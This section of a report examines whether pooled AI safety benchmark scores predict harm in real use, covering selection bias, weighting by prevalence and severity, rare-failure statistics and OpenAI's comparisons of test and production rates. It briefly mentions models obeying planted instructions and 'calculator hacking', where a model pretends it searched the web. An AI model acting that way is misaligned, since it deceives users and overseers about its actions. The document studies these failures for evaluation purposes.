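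## Whether a pooled score predicts harm in use

Even if every developer published every result, a pooled score would describe only the cases that benchmark authors chose to write. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know how often it will act unsafely in the company's own work, and how much damage that will do.

### Chosen cases and real use

Benchmark authors look for cases that make models fail, so unsafe rates on tests are usually far higher than in use. Suppose an agent acts unsafely in a proportion p of real tasks, and authors are k times as likely to pick a task on which it would fail as one on which it would not. The unsafe rate on the benchmark is then:

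benchmark rate = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If p is 1 in 1,000 and k is 100, the benchmark rate is 9%. An analyst who knew k could calculate the true rate from this. But benchmark authors mostly invent their cases instead of drawing them from real tasks, so k is unknown and probably differs between benchmarks.

Weighting by precision cannot fix this, just as it cannot fix the errors of a shared judge. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrated the problem with a set of chatbot conversations in which users had rated every response. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as others. Larger samples did not remove the resulting bias in average satisfaction. They recommend probability samples, in which every case has a known chance of selection.

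Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that even a benchmark on which the agent never fails puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test cases to real ones. All the failures could lie in situations that are rare in the benchmark and common in use. Kaur also compared prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 with each other and 0.06 with the real queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks.

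Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found no clear agreement on how to close this gap.

### Weighting by exposure

One partial correction is to weight each kind of failure by how often users create the conditions for it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses that pass or fail. They suggest this calculation for each category of request:

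expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. The prevalence figures come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The table shows the results for Claude 3 Haiku.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Expected unsafe replies per 1,000 queries |
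|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.01 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.07 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11.5 |

The model failed to refuse 15% of requests about violence and 19% of requests for sexual content, yet the expected number of unsafe replies is about ten times as high for sexual content. These figures come from the paper's appendix. A shorter table in the main text swaps the refusal rates and results for the last two categories.

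This weighting preserves the ranking of models within a category but not for the total, contrary to what Yu and colleagues say. Claude 3 Opus refused more often than Meta's Llama 3 8B in three of the four categories, and its equal-weight average refusal rate was higher (85% against 83%). When the categories are weighted by prevalence, however, Claude 3 Opus would give about 20 unsafe replies per 1,000 queries and Llama 3 8B about 14, because Claude 3 Opus refused fewer requests for sexual content. For a service with users like WildChat's, the equal-weight average would rank the model with more unsafe replies as safer.

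The calculation assumes that a model is as likely to refuse a real request as a test prompt in the same category. WildChat's users may also not be typical, because they agreed to make their conversations public in return for free access.

### Adding severity

A score based only on how often failures occur counts an obscene story and help with an attack as equally bad. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Li and colleagues surveyed 40 agent benchmarks and found that only ToolEmu and ODCV-Bench weight failures by severity.

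Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate by both prevalence and severity. For a deployment with several risks, an analyst can add up the results:

expected harm = Σ (exposure × unsafe rate × severity)

Exposure is the number of times the agent will encounter each risk, and severity is the average harm from one unsafe act. In a hypothetical example, two companies deploy the same model, one as a public assistant and the other as a purchasing agent that reads suppliers' emails.

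| Risk | Unsafe rate | Cost of one unsafe act | Assistant: cases a month | Assistant: expected cost | Purchasing agent: cases a month | Purchasing agent: expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10% | $200 | 200 | $4,000 | 0 | $0 |
| Planted instructions | 20% | $5,000 | 1 | $1,000 | 50 | $50,000 |
| Pressure to break a rule | 30% | $1,000 | 0 | $0 | 100 | $30,000 |
| **Total** | | | | **$5,000** | | **$80,000** |

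The average unsafe rate is 20% for both companies. The purchasing agent would commit about twice as many unsafe acts as the assistant, at 16 times the cost. If the developer halved the unsafe rate for harmful requests, the average would fall to 18% for both, but only the first company would save anything.

Real inputs are much less certain. Yu and colleagues estimated the yearly cost of copyright claims for a chatbot service that receives 3.65 million queries a year. They assumed that 1% of queries are relevant jailbreaks, that 0.6% of those succeed, that 0.2% of the successes lead to a lawsuit, and that the average award is about $31,600. Multiplying these by the number of queries gives roughly $14,000. But the 1% covers jailbreaks of every kind, because no estimate exists for copyright alone. The 0.2% is the ratio of lawsuits to takedown notices, and most unsafe replies would probably never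 lead to a notice. Using the paper's high-severity award of $2.9 million would multiply the total by about 90.

A harm estimate that accounts for exposure can also reflect how many people use a model more than how safely it responds. Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell short of the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT.

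A regulator deciding which product to examine first would want that total. A school choosing between the two models would need the burden per interaction, since its pupils would use whichever model it picked. Dividing each model's published burden by its estimated number of interactions gives 0.34 for the OpenAI model and 0.52 for the Anthropic one, which reverses their ranking by total burden.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

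Severe harms can matter even if they are very rare, but benchmarks are often too small to detect them. If an agent fails with probability p in each independent case, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n cases without a failure. The 95% upper limit for p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the statistical "rule of three" comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested carried out none of 50 InjecAgent attacks, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3/50, or 6%. At that rate, an agent that met 1,000 similar attacks a month would carry out about 60 of them.

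Kaur calculates that an evaluator would need 29,956 independent cases without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the cases come in groups of m variants whose results have a correlation of ρ, the evaluator needs about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many. With ten variants per group and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1.9 times as many, or about 57,000 cases.

A test without failures can still be good evidence about common harms. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% is about 14 times as likely to pass every prompt as one with a rate of 1%. But a model with a rate of 0.05% is only 1.3 times as likely to do so as one with a rate of 0.1%, so the same result is weak evidence about which of those two rates is correct.

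Pooling helps if the benchmarks test the same risk under the same conditions. Pooling ten such benchmarks, each with 50 cases and no failures, would lower the upper limit on the failure rate from 6% to 0.6%. If the benchmarks test ten different risks, the 0.6% limit applies only to the average of the ten failure rates. Nine of the rates could be zero and the tenth 6%, and a company might deploy the agent mainly where it faces the tenth risk.

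### Test scores against production data

The most direct way to check whether test scores predict behaviour in use is to compare them with records from real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. An LLM judge graded about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The test scores came from "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had previously made models misbehave.

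They forecast GPT-5.4's production rates in two ways. First, they estimated how test scores had related to production rates in the three earlier models. Second, they replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted the violations. The last four columns of the table give rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Unsafe on Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.4 in production | Forecast from test scores | Forecast from replay | GPT-5.2 in production |
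|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 24.9 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.2 |
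| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| **Total** | | **274** | **168** | **208** | **225** |

The test rate was about 60 times the production rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence, so no single conversion factor links test scores to production rates. The categories ranked in roughly the same order in the test as in production, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

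A pooled score does worse at ranking the models. The next table shows the average of each model's nine test scores and the sum of its nine production rates.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe rate on Challenging Prompts | 7.7% | 11.4% | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Total in production, per 100,000 replies | 195 | 233 | 225 | 274 |

The average moved in the right direction at each release, but its rank correlation with the production total across the four models is zero. GPT-5.4 looks safer than GPT-5 on the test average, yet its production total was 41% higher. Four models are too few to establish whether the average predicts harm in use, and ChatGPT's users and system prompts also changed between releases.

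Williams and colleagues looked at the 13 cases in which a category's production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The test scores predicted the direction of the change in seven cases, and replay predicted it in 12. Three of the test's six misses were for extremism, where every model scored 0%, so the test could not predict any change.

Replay was not reliably better than assuming that nothing would change. In the first table, GPT-5.2's production total is closer to GPT-5.4's than either forecast is, so assuming no change would have been more accurate. Over a wider set of 20 categories, Williams and colleagues could not show that replay beat this assumption. Replay's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual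 rate was 35.2.

Replay is also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, which is possible because the evaluator knows how likely each conversation was to be chosen.

Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) did this with WildChat, and their estimates differed from production rates by a factor of about three on average. Within each category, the WildChat and production rankings of five OpenAI models had an average correlation of 0.57. But for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors in the estimated rates were about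 37 times as large as for the rest.

Sheahan and Carroll also found some support for a general safety score. They used WildChat to compare models from several developers, and also looked at results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing high-stakes misbehaviour in invented conversations. Across the eleven models in both comparisons, the rank correlation was 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal a broad tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high, or because common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, largely determine Petri's overall scores too.

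Replaying an agent's work is harder, because each step depends on files and services that may have changed since. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, then tested whether another model could tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had the original session, the code files, past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The second figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but a realistic simulation does not guarantee accurate forecasts.

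Both studies come from OpenAI, and in both the production rate is the share of replies that an LLM judge marked as violations. Neither measures whether anyone came to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

No published study appears to compare agents' benchmark scores with incident records. Li and colleagues list the lack of validation against incident data among the field's main weaknesses. Such a study would need to observe agents over a very large number of tasks. Suppose one agent causes 10 incidents per million tasks and another causes 20. After a million tasks each, a gap of 10 incidents would be only 1.8 times its standard error, so chance could still explain it. The researchers would also need to know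 how many tasks each agent had done and the risks they involved, because an agent with fewer incidents may have had easier work.
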